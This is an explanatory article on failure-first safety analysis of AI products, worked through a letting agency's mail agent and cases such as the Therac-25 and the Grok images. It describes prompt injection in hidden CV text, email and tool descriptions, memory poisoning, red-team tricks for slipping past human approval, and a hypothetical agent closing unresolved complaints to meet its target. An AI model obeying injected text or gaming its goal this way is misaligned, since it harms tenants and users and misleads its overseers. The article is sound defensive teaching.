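# Failure-first analysis of AI products: finding what could go wrong from the system, the actors and the targets

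## What failure-first analysis is and where it came from

Failure-first analysis is a way of designing software in which, before and while building a product, a team works out how it might fail and how people might misuse it. The team then writes a plan for each failure scenario. A failure scenario describes a sequence of events in which the product harms someone or does something its builders must respond to. These scenarios include accidents, such as a chatbot giving a patient the wrong dose, and misuse, such as a man using a photo-sharing app to find out where his former wife lives.

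Teams draw up the list of possible failures in three passes. Suppose the product is an AI assistant that summarises job applications for a recruiter. In the system-first pass, the team takes each component in turn and asks what happens if it goes wrong or receives bad input. For example, a summary might omit a qualification, or a scanned page might arrive garbled. Users count as components, so the list also includes a recruiter who stops opening the applications and trusts the summaries. In the actor-first pass, the team asks what people might try to achieve with the product, and how. An applicant might hide text in a CV to get a better summary. In the target-first pass, the team asks whom the product could affect, what makes some of them more vulnerable, and how they could respond. Applicants with unusual careers may come out badly in a short summary, and most won't know that software wrote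 it, so they can't contest it.

The team then needs a plan for each scenario. Yonatan Zunger gives four options in *Our Responsibility As Engineers*, the slides of a 2024 talk: eliminate the failure, reduce its severity or frequency, give users a way to solve it themselves, or have a response plan for when it happens. A response plan, also called a playbook, contains written instructions for detecting the failure, limiting the harm and deciding who acts. A team can combine these options. If it makes a failure rarer, it still needs a response plan for the residual failure, which is one that can happen after all the preventive measures are in place. The team puts the scenarios, the plans and a description of the system into a written safety plan.

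Failure-first analysis starts with the first idea for the product and ends when the product shuts down. In *Navigating AI Safety and Security Challenges with Yonatan Zunger* (2024), an episode of Microsoft's security podcast The BlueHat Podcast, Zunger says to start this early because a small change to an early design can remove whole groups of problems and leave the product's main function intact, while the same change is almost impossible once the system exists. Zunger describes projects that came within two weeks of launch, ran into a basic problem, and went back to the architecture stage for six months.

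### How Zunger's method took shape

Zunger trained as a theoretical physicist, spent 14 years at Google on work ranging from search and storage to leading the technical side of its social products, and later became Microsoft's deputy chief information security officer for AI. The idea predates the Microsoft job. In March 2018, after news that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested data from 50 million Facebook accounts, Zunger (2018) pointed out in *Computer science faces an ethics crisis* that reliability specialists already work through "what-ifs" about computer failures, and argued that engineers should do the same for human consequences. In tweets from the same days, collected in Memex's *Will computer science have an ethical reckoning?*, Zunger told programmers to think like site reliability engineers, the people who keep large online services running, and to count bad actors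 among the ways a system can fail. A year later, in the abstract of a conference talk, *Privacy, Triage, and Risk*, Zunger (2019) described privacy threats that range from rare catastrophes to dispersed, continuous damage, and called these the two things people understand worst.

Zunger (2022) laid out a two-step method in *When, not if*, a December 2022 article for LeadDev, a publication for engineering leaders. First, the team lists everything that could go wrong, with the consequences and an estimated frequency, and looks for combinations of failures. Then it writes a playbook for each entry, covering how staff will notice the event, what they should do, when and to whom they should escalate, and what information the decision-maker will need. Zunger offered this in place of the usual scoring of risks by likelihood times impact.

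The 2022 article gives no procedure for finding failures. Its long example is a Google storage system, where the dangers range from scheduled maintenance at one data centre to the sudden loss of every data centre in a city. An engineer can find all of these by asking which equipment might stop working, but that question would not lead anyone to the man with the photo-sharing app. Zunger's later versions add a procedure for finding such failures.

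Zunger described the three passes in the August 2024 podcast. He called the middle one "attacker-first" but widened it to include anyone who uses the system for a purpose its builders did not intend. The name became "actor-first" in the LeadDev slides from September 2024, which fits the wider meaning better because many people who use a product in unintended ways are not attackers. The slides also expand each pass. The system-first pass now includes users as components, the actor-first pass includes the circumstances in which people use the software, and the target-first pass includes how those affected could respond.

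The playbook's place in the method also changed between 2022 and 2024. In the article it was the whole method, and prevention followed from it, because a team that kept carrying out a laborious response would have reason to automate it or to redesign the system so that the failure could no longer occur. On The BlueHat Podcast, Zunger puts redesign first, as the best choice wherever it is possible. For failures that redesign cannot remove, the team writes out the failure chain, the ordered steps that must all happen for the scenario to end in harm. It then looks for intervention points, the steps at which a change would prevent or reduce the harm. Comparing these points across scenarios often reveals a few changes that help with many of them. The playbook comes last and covers the failures that still occur. Zunger includes tools for users in this last stage, such as a button for dismissing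 an abusive comment. In the slides, letting users solve the problem themselves is a separate response.

The versions written for AI products are broader and say less about technique. The abstract of a 2025 conference keynote, BlueHat IL's *What does AI safety and security mean?* (2025), puts malfunctions, malicious use, security vulnerabilities and "complex societal effects" side by side as things to design for. In May 2025 came a post on Microsoft's security blog, Zunger's *How to deploy AI safely*, for companies that buy AI systems as well as those that build them. It contains four principles:

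- Understand what might go wrong in the system, and have a plan for each of those things.
- Analyse the entire system, including the humans, for any type of failure.
- Do this from the day the idea arises until the day the project shuts down.
- Put the risks and the plans in writing.

Zunger does not name the three passes in the post and leaves how to find failures, which he calls "the hard part", to later materials. The post's examples of a plan also differ slightly from those in the slides. They include letting the larger system compensate when one component fails, but omit ways for users to help themselves. *Applying security fundamentals to AI*, a post of 31 March 2026 that Microsoft lists under Zunger's name, repeats the four principles and adds the advice to group failures after brainstorming so that one measure can deal with a whole set.

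The full method combines the passes and the four responses, which date from 2024, with the written safety plan, which dates from 2025. Zunger argues for all of it from experience at Google and Microsoft, and cites no trial comparing teams that used it with teams that did not.

### Two older disciplines

Zunger does not claim the principles are new and calls them general safety engineering, as applicable to a school field trip as to cloud software. On the podcast, Zunger divides engineering into the study of how systems will work and the study of how they will fail, and complains that computer science has separated the two. The method grew out of safety engineering and computer security, which McDermid (2025), in *AI Safety and Security*, dates to the 1950s and 1960s respectively. McDermid adds that the two disciplines have never been well integrated, although people have long known that a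 security hole can lead to a safety failure.

The habit of analysing more than the machine comes from safety engineering. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, traces a field called System Safety, which American aerospace and defence engineers have practised since the 1950s. They build safety into the system as a whole rather than leaving it to the operators. Leveson, an MIT professor with 40 years in the field, is scornful of industries that have many accidents and blame them on the people at the controls. Zunger's slides make the same point about software, calling "operator error" a euphemism for bad interface design. Analysts treat the software and the people and procedures around it as one system, called a sociotechnical system.

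Safety engineers also have formal ways of finding hazards, and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) considers several for AI. In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers take each part of a machine and record how it could fail and what would follow. The system-first pass resembles a quick, informal version of this. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work back to the combinations of faults that could produce it. A newer technique, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), grew out of Leveson's work. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that AI companies without a structured method try it, with one or two people working on a single threat. The paper estimates that someone already in system safety could learn it in a few weeks. A product team can begin Zunger's passes the afternoon it learns about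 them, but they are less rigorous, because their three sets of open questions don't show the team how much it has missed.

The other source of failure-first analysis is threat modelling, the security practice of finding, at design time, how someone could attack or abuse a system. Adam Shostack, who was responsible for threat modelling in Microsoft's secure development programme, sorted its variants by where they start. Shostack (2008), *Experiences Threat Modeling At Microsoft*, calls them asset-centric, attacker-centric and software-centric. His magazine column *Reinvigorate your Threat Modeling Process* compares them to defending a house, where a householder can start from the valuables, the burglars, or the doors and windows. In software, an asset-centric modeller lists things such as a database of credit card numbers and asks how an attacker might get at them. An attacker-centric modeller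 asks who might want them and what those people can do, though Shostack doubted that teams could learn to do this reliably. A software-centric modeller draws a diagram of the program and asks what can go wrong with each element. In *Strategies for Threat Modeling*, a chapter of his book on the subject, Shostack says that focusing on software is usually the most appropriate approach.

Two of Zunger's three starting points have clear counterparts in Shostack's column. System-first analysis starts from the diagram, and actor-first analysis starts from the attacker but also considers innocent, unexpected users. The schemes differ on the third, the targets. Shostack defines digital assets as things an attacker wants to read, tamper with or deny to their owner. The column's example of a house is broader, with the family among the assets, and the weather and children falling into the pool among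 the worries. Shostack leaves out people and accidents when the column turns to software. Its checklist, STRIDE, lists six kinds of threat, from impersonation to gaining forbidden privileges, and each breaches a security property. Someone who sends cruel comments through a social network, from a genuine account and within its permissions, breaches none of these properties, but a team that starts from the recipient will find the scenario at once.

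Failure-first analysis changes threat modelling mainly by starting from the people who may come to harm instead of from assets. It also puts all the problems in a single list. Zunger argues for the single list on organisational grounds in the May 2025 post. A security team may call something a privacy problem while the privacy team calls it a security problem, and then neither deals with it.

Microsoft also teaches another version. Its February 2026 guidance, *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, has a section headed "Start with assets, not attacks". It defines assets much more broadly than Shostack does, with user safety and user trust at the top, and covers accidental misuse as well as deliberate attack. This approach and the target-first pass will often produce the same entries. But the target-first pass requires a team to name the users who are in danger,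 while "user safety" is a single item for everybody that the team can tick off without doing so.

### Software that errs in normal operation

Ordinary software mostly errs because someone built it wrong or something broke, but a language model can give a wrong answer even when it is working properly. Zunger calls error intrinsic to how AI works, and advises anyone who needs the right answer every time to use something else. For everyone else, it is useful to plan what the rest of the system does when the model is wrong. Zunger finds this less alarming than it sounds, since organisations have always built dependable processes out of people who make mistakes. The working rule in the May 2025 post is to imagine a room full of well-meaning, inexperienced new hires in place of the AI, and to add the checks one would want for them.

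Microsoft acknowledges in the March 2026 post that the comparison has a limit, because an AI system confuses the data it is processing with its instructions far more readily than a person does. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an AI system wrongly treats text in its material as instructions. The post's example is a line in some CVs, in white letters on a white background, that orders the AI to describe the candidate as an excellent fit. A new hire who found that line would recognize it as a trick. The example also shows why separate lists for accidents and attacks fit AI badly, because the hidden line is both bad input to a component and a deliberate trick by the applicant.

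Harm can also come from overreliance, which is when the person reading an AI system's output accepts it even though it is wrong. In Microsoft's podcast *AI safety first*, Zunger ranks misplaced trust as the number one way AI hurts people. One example in the podcast, from before chatbots, is software that recommended criminal sentences in American courts by predicting who would offend again. Its makers could not observe who commits crimes, so they used data on who had been charged, which in the United States depends heavily on race. Zunger says courts accepted the recommendations almost automatically. The makers had never asked what would happen when the software made a mistake.

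An AI agent, which uses tools to take actions such as sending mail or running code, can do damage before anyone has read its output. Microsoft warns that failures in such systems can compound quickly from one component to the next. Scale adds to the risk. Behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a product with users around the world, so even a very rare failure needs a plan.

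Microsoft's two accounts of what AI changes seem contradictory because they refer to different traditions. According to the February 2026 guidance, AI systems break many of the assumptions behind threat modelling, which developed around programs that do the same thing every time. Zunger wrote in May 2025 that new technologies do not fundamentally change how engineers design for safety. Safety engineers have always had to plan around an unpredictable component, the human operator.

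## Starting from the system: components, inputs and users

The team starts the system-first pass by drawing a box for each part of the product and each group of people who use it, with arrows for the data that passes between them. For each box, it asks the two questions in Zunger's slides: what happens if this component fails, and what happens if it gets bad input? Bad input can be malformed (a scan with half the page missing), malicious (a message written to mislead the software) or just unexpected (a message in Polish, when the team assumed English).

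A team is unlikely to ask what could go wrong with a component that is missing from its system diagram. *Uncover Security Design Flaws Using The STRIDE Approach*, by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, shows how easily a component can be left out. It uses the example of a system that collects accounting files from a company's sales staff and analyses them. The first diagram shows data entering the analysis database but nobody reading it, because the customer never mentioned any readers. Hernan and colleagues suggest checking that every data store has a user who reads it or writes to it, and that a program carries out every movement of data. They also draw a dotted line, called a trust boundary, between the parts the team trusts and the parts it doesn't.

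Suppose a letting agency, which manages rented flats for their owners, builds an AI agent to answer tenants' mail. The agent looks up the tenancy records, keeps notes on earlier exchanges in a memory, and sends routine replies by itself. An employee approves any reply about money. The questions might produce these answers:

| Component | If it errs | If it gets bad input |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | It files a report of a gas leak as spam. | A tenant sends only a photo, and the agent receives an empty message. |
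| Tenancy records | The database is down, and the agent replies without it. | A clerk enters two tenants under one name, and each can get the other's details. |
| Language model | It promises a rent cut that nobody approved. | A message contains hidden text that orders it to forward other tenants' mail. |
| Memory | It loses the note that a tenant is deaf, and the agent arranges a phone call. | The model notes that a tenant is leaving, when the tenant only asked how to. |
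| Sending program | It sends the same reply forty times. | A tenant wrote from a shared address, and the whole household reads about the arrears. |
| Employee | They approve replies without reading them. | The draft leaves out the tenant's question, so they approve an answer to something else. |
| Tenant | They give the wrong flat number. | They take a friendly reply as a binding promise. |

Counting people as components also means the team has to plan for safeguards failing. The agency may have added the employee to catch the model's mistakes, but the employee can fail too.

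The answers describe what an error would do in this product, so the team can't get them by testing the model alone. Jeffrey Snover's blog post *AI Safety Is a Category Error* gives the example of an app that decides whether a photo shows a hot dog. If the app mistakes a sausage for a hot dog, nobody is hurt. The same model would be dangerous if it recommended diagnoses in a rural emergency room without a doctor checking its recommendations.

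### Five ways an analysis can go wrong

"What happens if the model errs?" is a broad question, and a team will answer it better by taking one kind of error at a time. Zunger lists five, which apply to people as well as AI whenever they analyse something, recommend something or make a decision:

- Bad input: the data is wrong, so the result is too. A clerk mistypes the rent, and the agent demands arrears from someone who has paid in full.
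- Misinterpreted data: the data is right but means something else. In Zunger's example, an analysis of loan applicants expects the average length of continuous employment over five years and receives the average length of each job. A consultant who has never been out of work looks unemployable.
- Hallucination: the output contains something that the data doesn't support. The agent cites a clause that isn't in the lease.
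- Omission: the output leaves out something that changes the meaning. The agent tells the employee that a tenant's boiler has stopped, but not that the tenant can smell gas.
- Unexpected preferences: the output gives weight to the wrong things. The agency wants urgent messages first, and the agent ranks long, fluent complaints above short ones in poor English.

A model can reason correctly and still reach the wrong answer if its data is bad or misinterpreted, so the team has to examine its inputs. Zunger considers the risk of misinterpretation high wherever information passes from one team to another or from a machine to a person. The employee can catch a hallucinated clause by opening the lease, but nothing in a summary shows that it has left out the smell of gas. Unexpected preferences may not be visible in any single output. Zunger advises teams to log decisions and check which factors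 drive them.

### Tools, memory and text that acts as an instruction

An agent can act before anyone reads its output, so each of its tools needs its own box on the diagram. For each tool, the analyst asks what the worst command would do if the tool carried it out perfectly.

An error stored in an AI system's memory can affect what the system does later. Microsoft's April 2025 taxonomy of the ways agents fail includes a case study of memory poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts what an agent remembers and uses the false entries to extract data. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds that a single successful injection is enough, because the agent carries the planted instruction into later sessions.

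Because of prompt injection, any arrow that brings text to an agent's model can carry an instruction, whereas an arrow labelled "customer message" in an ordinary program carries only data. This includes text few people would think of as input, such as the description that tells the model what a tool is for. Someone who tampers with that description can change what the agent does without touching its code. The risk is practical. The marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework released in January 2026, turned out to contain 336 malicious plugins.

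For an agent, then, the team should also ask who can write the content that travels along each arrow into the model. Anyone with an email address can write to the letting agency's mailbox, and the model reads the mailbox and writes to the memory. So anyone with an email address may be able to write to the memory, although the drawing shows no arrow between them.

### STRIDE and FMEA

A team that asks open questions finds only the failures its members happen to think of. Two older procedures are more systematic because they set the questions about each component in advance.

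To apply STRIDE, a team draws the diagram, looks up which of the six threats apply to each type of element, and writes down how each could occur. It then works on the threats until it is comfortable with those that remain. In the scheme that Hernan and colleagues describe, programs face all six threats, while stored data and data in transit face three and outside parties two:

| Threat | What the attacker does | Applies to | In the mail agent |
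|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretends to be someone else | Programs, outside parties | A stranger writes from an address that resembles a tenant's. |
| Tampering | Changes data or code | Programs, stored data, data in transit | A stranger plants a false note in the memory. |
| Repudiation | Does something and plausibly denies it | Programs, outside parties | A tenant gives notice and later denies it. |
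| Information disclosure | Reads what they shouldn't | Programs, stored data, data in transit | A tenant gets a reply that quotes a neighbour's complaint. |
| Denial of service | Stops the system working | Programs, stored data, data in transit | A stranger sends ten thousand messages and fills the mailbox. |
| Elevation of privilege | Does what they have no permission to do | Programs | A tenant's message makes the agent issue a refund. |

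If the diagram has two programs, three data stores, two groups of people and ten data flows, the scheme gives 12 + 9 + 4 + 30 = 55 questions, and the team knows when it has asked them all. But STRIDE treats people as end points outside the system. The only questions about them are whether they are who they say they are and whether they might deny what they did, so none of the 55 would lead the team to the employee who approves replies without reading them.

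Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) covers accidents by recording how each part of a system could fail and what the consequences would be. Engineers have used it since the 1940s, when it was applied to military technology (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, *From Silos to Systems*, 2024). In many versions, analysts also estimate how often each component will fail and combine the estimates into a figure for the system. The agency's sending program, for example, might send nothing, send twice, or send to the wrong address. If it sends nothing, a tenant waits for a repair that nobody has booked.

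In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a paper for the security firm Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) argues that FMEA is unsuitable for AI. FMEA relies on hardware parts failing at random, at rates engineers have measured. Software failures are systematic, meaning they come from the design and recur until someone changes it. A machine-learning model is even harder to analyze because its designers determine how it learns but not what it learns.

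This is a strong argument against the arithmetic but a weaker one against the list, since a team doesn't need to know how often the model will invent a clause to ask what happens if it does. Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own AI products to find weaknesses, used FMEA this way. Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, the white paper behind the 2025 list, reports that the analysis identified several failures that occur only in agents.

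### The Therac-25

Between June 1985 and January 1987, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses. The machine is the first example in Zunger's slides. The standard account is Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), which differs from the slides in several details that matter here.

The machine treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. It made X-rays by firing an electron beam about 100 times stronger at a target. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path: magnets to spread the electrons, or the target and a filter for X-rays. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive a huge dose.

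The previous model, the Therac-20, had interlocks, which are devices that physically prevent a machine from running in a dangerous state. In the Therac-25, the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), replaced many of them with software checks, but these had gaps. The slides are wrong that no safety check replaced the old interlock. They also say that the Therac-6, like the Therac-20, used an interlock to select modes, but the Therac-6 produced only X-rays.

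One gap led to an overdose in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986. An operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, moved the cursor up to change it to "e" for electrons, and pressed return through the remaining fields. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets but stopped detecting changes partway through. It moved the turntable to the electron position but kept the beam settings for X-rays, and apparently had no check for the mismatch. The slides describe the fault as switching modes within eight seconds. Leveson and Turner add that the operator also had to return the cursor to the bottom of the screen in that time, so only a fast typist could trigger it. A second accident happened at Tyler three weeks later, and AECL's engineers couldn't reproduce it until the hospital's physicist told them to type quickly.

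The patient should have received 180 rads, a unit of radiation dose, but later simulations suggested he received between 16,500 and 25,000. The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the prescribed one. A sheet on the machine listed the code as "dose input 2", which an AECL technician later said meant a dose either too high or too low. According to the slides, the messages didn't distinguish dangerous faults from trivial ones. The machine did have two levels of response, but this fault triggered the milder one, a "pause" that the operator could clear with a single key. She pressed it, as she usually did after a pause, and the machine fired again as the patient was getting up. She couldn't see or hear him because the room's video and audio links weren't working. At another clinic, a therapist reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days.

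A different fault, called a "miscellaneous bug" in the slides, caused the last accident, in Yakima, Washington. The program used a counter to show whether it still needed to check the turntable, and zero meant that no check was needed. The counter could only go up to 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th increment and the program skipped the check. The operator pressed a button at one of those moments, and the beam came on while the turntable was in the position for lining up the patient.

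The slides list three deaths and three severe injuries. Leveson and Turner attribute three deaths to the overdoses or their complications, although one of those patients already had terminal cancer. A fourth patient died of cancer and would otherwise have needed a hip replacement because of the radiation. A fifth lost a breast and the use of an arm. The sixth needed surgery and skin grafts but recovered with minor disability.

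A team could have seen the danger without finding either programming error, by asking what would happen if the software set the beam for one mode and the turntable for the other. AECL's fault tree analysis of the machine's safety in March 1983 gave "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 in a billion, without justification, and apparently considered only hardware faults as causes. After the accidents, AECL carried out an FMEA that allowed for any combination of software faults. It was part of a wider safety analysis that led AECL to add interlocks that worked independently of the computer.

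The Therac-20's software contained the same editing error. At the University of Chicago, a physicist noticed that fuses blew whenever a new class of students began using the machine. The students were triggering the error by editing the settings in unusual ways, but the protective circuits kept the beam off and no one was hurt.

### Accidents in which no component fails

The Therac-25 is an easy case for the system-first pass because something in it was broken. Leveson and Turner call this fairly unusual. They write that most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements, which the software then carries out as specified.

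The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives examples of accidents in which the components worked as designed. A rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off. When some of the cars were on a ferry, its movement triggered the device, and they blocked the deck until tow trucks arrived. On the Mars Polar Lander, engineers knew that the landing legs would produce a false signal as they unfolded, but nobody had put this in the software's requirements. The software treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. During a planned test, a Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and fired a dummy missile. The software was designed to substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed, and because an antenna was in the way of the dummy, it fired a live one.

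In a related argument about AI, Khlaaf says that a system can do harm by meeting its specification, so a search for faults will miss some of the danger. FMEA looks for defects in components, and threat modelling looks for threats to the system rather than harm the system could do to others. Hernan and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to STRIDE. They cannot show that components that are each safe from a threat will stay safe from it when combined, and they note that threats often appear only when systems are combined.

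The objection is decisive against a pass that asks only what happens when each part breaks. Zunger's question about bad input finds some of the problems that such a pass misses. Someone who asked what the lander's software would do with a false signal from the legs would have found that problem. Someone who asked what the anti-theft device would do on a moving ferry would have found that one too, if the ferry was on the drawing. Neither question would reveal the missile problem, because the pilot gave the right command and the software followed its design.

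System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the harm and works towards the components. It has four steps, which would go as follows for the letting agency:

1. The team names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a dangerous state of the whole system, so "the model hallucinates" isn't one. Here the loss is that an intruder enters a tenant's home, and the hazard is that someone with no right to enter has a working door code.
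2. The team draws who or what controls what. Each controller gives commands, receives feedback, and acts on some picture of the situation. The agent sends door codes to tenants, and its picture comes from the tenancy records.
3. For each command, the team asks when it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or, if it lasts for some time, to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Withholding a code is dangerous if the tenant is locked out on a freezing night. Sending one is dangerous if the person asking has moved out.
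4. The team asks how each dangerous command could come about. Suppose a flatmate leaves in the morning and the office updates its records overnight. If the flatmate asks for the new code at noon, the agent sends it. The records are on schedule and the agent has followed its instructions. The employee never sees the reply, because it isn't about money.

Step 3 would have caught the problem with the Navy missile, because analysts ask at that step when a command would be dangerous even if everything works. STPA also treats people like any other controller, so analysts can ask the same questions about the employee's approvals. Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on three AI systems: a model that predicts sepsis in premature babies, a reinforcement learning system and an image generator. They found that the steps worked for these systems with a few adaptations, and they wrote a guideline, PHASE,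 for analysts with no training in system safety.

A product team can meet part of the objection with less work. It can examine the connections between components as well as the components themselves, for example by asking what happens if the tenancy records are a day old. It can also ask what would happen if each component did exactly what its designers intended at the worst possible moment. Zunger similarly warns in the talk that teams concentrate on testing the model, although most failures arise where it joins the rest of the system. A team also doesn't have to use one method for the whole product. Leveson and Thomas say that an STPA needs only one controller, one command and one controlled process to start, so a team can reserve it for the few actions that could do serious harm and use the simple questions elsewhere.

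### Microsoft's list of agent failures

After doing its own analysis, a team building an agent can compare its results with Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failures. The 2025 version draws on tests by Microsoft's red team, advice from other groups in the company and interviews with outside developers. It separates security failures, such as an attacker changing what the agent is trying to do, from safety failures, such as an agent serving some users worse than others. It also separates failures found only in agents from those that other AI systems share, such as hallucination.

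In June 2026, after a year of testing agents in use, the red team added seven entries. They would apply to the letting agency as follows:

- Supply chain compromise: the agency installs a plugin for booking repairs, and its description contains instructions to copy every message to an outside address.
- Goal hijacking: a plumber's email asks the agent to "speed up repairs" by always recommending the plumber's firm. The request looks like part of the job, but it changes what the agent is working towards.
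- Trust escalation between agents: a landlord's AI agent claims to have the manager's authority, and the agency's agent doesn't check.
- Visual attack: a photo of a damp wall contains tiny text that a person wouldn't notice and the agent treats as an instruction. Microsoft lists this mainly for agents that operate a computer through its screen.
- Session contamination: a tenant mentions early in a long exchange that the agency has waived its fees, and the agent's later replies build on the claim.
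- Plugin abuse: the agency connects its agent to several tools through the Model Context Protocol, the usual standard for doing so, and one malicious tool changes how the agent uses the others.
- Capability disclosure: a tenant asks which replies need approval and learns how to word a request so that nobody reviews it.

Microsoft advises teams to check whether each entry can occur in their system, under what conditions, and whether they have anything that would detect or prevent it. Teams will find attacks in the list that they hadn't thought of, but all seven additions concern security. None describes the tenant who takes a friendly reply as a binding promise, a failure the team can find only by examining its own product. The list also goes out of date quickly. The first version was largely a forecast, and a year of testing disproved some of its predictions and revealed failures nobody had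 anticipated.

In those tests, the red team most consistently succeeded in getting around human approval. It sometimes sent people so many requests that they stopped reading them, or split an action into small steps, none of which clearly needed review, although the combined result did. For example, the letting agency's employee could approve a change of contact address, then a replacement key, then delivery to the new address, without making an obvious mistake at any point.

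## Starting from the actors: what people might try to do with the product

Zunger's slides list three questions for the actor-first pass: what might someone want to achieve with this software, how might they do it, and under what circumstances are they using it? These questions apply equally well to a thief, a bored employee or a frightened customer.

To answer "how", the team can imagine someone using a working feature for another purpose. Zunger's example is Google+, the social network Google launched in 2011. The only facts members had to make public were their name, picture and gender. Google needed the gender for grammar, because in many languages software can't write "Ana shared a picture with you" without knowing whether Ana is a man or a woman. As soon as the service opened, people used the feature to find women and pass around links to their pictures.

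People could turn the features of the letting agency's mail agent to other purposes in the same way:

| Actor | Goal | Feature used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenant's former partner | Find out where the tenant lives now | The agent answers questions about tenancies. | It confirms the new address. |
| A swindler | Collect other people's rent | The agent passes on messages from landlords. | Tenants get the swindler's bank details from the agency's own address. |
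| An employee | Get a flat for a friend | Staff can correct the agent's notes. | The agent tells other applicants that the flat has gone. |
| A landlord | Avoid tenants who ask for repairs | The agent summarises past correspondence. | Tenants who complained about damp lose their homes. |
| A tenant facing eviction | Get free legal advice | The agent answers questions about the lease. | The tenant believes a wrong answer and misses a court deadline. |
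| A tenant who smells gas | Get help quickly | The agent replies at any hour. | The tenant waits for a reply and doesn't call the emergency line. |

An actor's circumstances can determine whether a safeguard will work. The former partner probably knows the tenant's date of birth and previous address, so a security check that asks for them is useless. The tenant who smells gas may be writing at three in the morning, when nobody at the agency is reading the mail. An actor's goal also suggests how much effort they will make. The swindler will try another agency if this one takes too long, but the former partner may keep going for months.

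### Outsiders, employees and well-meaning users

Microsoft's February 2026 guidance suggests asking who the adversary is, what they want, and how the system could help them, intentionally or not. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which describes the work of Microsoft's red team, reports that basic tricks often work as well as attacks that need mathematical access to the model, and sometimes better. A product team with no AI researchers can therefore think of many realistic attacks.

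Insiders already have permission to use the system, so a login screen won't stop them from misusing it. Zunger's slides include VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates how much danger a victim of domestic violence is in. A police officer answers 35 yes-or-no questions, and the resulting score affects how the police respond. Zunger criticises the designers for assuming the officer would be a neutral helper and for doing nothing to guard against insiders. An officer who was friendly with the violent partner could lower the score by changing a few answers.

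Other people use a product for something its builders never planned, without breaking any rule. A team that looks for intruders will miss the landlord in the table, who is a paying client of the agency and is only reading correspondence about their own property.

Well-meaning users can cause harm by misjudging what the product is or can do. Microsoft lists three common patterns of accidental misuse, which the agency could check one at a time:

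- Overestimation of intelligence: users think the system is more capable or reliable than it is. The tenant facing eviction treats the agent's answer as a lawyer's opinion.
- Unintended use: users apply the output in a setting it wasn't designed for, or assume there is a safeguard when there isn't. The tenant who smells gas assumes that someone is watching the mailbox for emergencies.
- Overreliance, which Microsoft typically puts down to a design that makes errors hard to spot. The employee approves a demand for arrears because the screen shows the draft but not the payments.

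Microsoft's red team plays well-meaning users as well as attackers. In one exercise, its members posed as people in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one, and studied how a chatbot responded over several messages. In another, they posed as an ordinary user and asked an image generator for pictures of people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without mentioning gender. They sent each request 50 times and labelled the images by hand to check for gender stereotypes. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it than when an attacker extracts the same content. They complain that most AI safety research nonetheless assumes an attacker.

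### When the AI itself is an actor

An AI agent belongs on the list of actors once it can choose its own steps and carry them out. Suppose the letting agency tells its AI agent to reduce the number of open complaints. The agent could do this by closing complaints that nobody has dealt with. The team is more likely to think of this if it asks how the agent might pursue its goal than if it asks what happens when the agent makes an error. For a program that labels photos, the system-first questions are enough, because someone else decides what to do with its answers.

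OpenAI's January 2025 system card for Operator, an agent that used a web browser on people's behalf, sorted risks by whether the user, the model or the website was misaligned, meaning harmful in its aims or behaviour. The distinction is useful because the same result can have different causes. If the agency's AI agent sends a tenant's details to a stranger, an employee may have asked it to, it may have misjudged who was writing, or an email may have contained a hidden instruction. Tighter staff permissions would help only with the first cause.

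In October 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued that companies should treat advanced models as insiders who may make mistakes or come under someone else's control. A team that does this doesn't need to settle whether a model has goals of its own. It can list the records the agent can read and the messages it can send, then ask what an employee with the same access could do by mistake or after taking a bribe. Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly write that if a model receives text from an untrusted source, designers must assume that it can produce any output, including any private information it has received.

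Listing the AI as an actor shouldn't replace listing the people who might misuse it. When an agent obeys a harmful request, someone is using it as a tool, and the team needs to know who would make that request and why the product would carry it out.

### The Grok images

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and it has its own account on Musk's social network, X. On 29 December 2025, X launched a feature that let people ask Grok to alter pictures. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported for The New York Times that users flooded the account with requests to undress women and children in real photos, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually. Grok posted the results publicly. According to The Decoder, the flood began on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini.

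In the terms of the table above, the actor was anyone on X who wanted a sexual picture of a particular person, and the feature was photo editing. The public reply made things worse because it published the picture in the same step as the edit.

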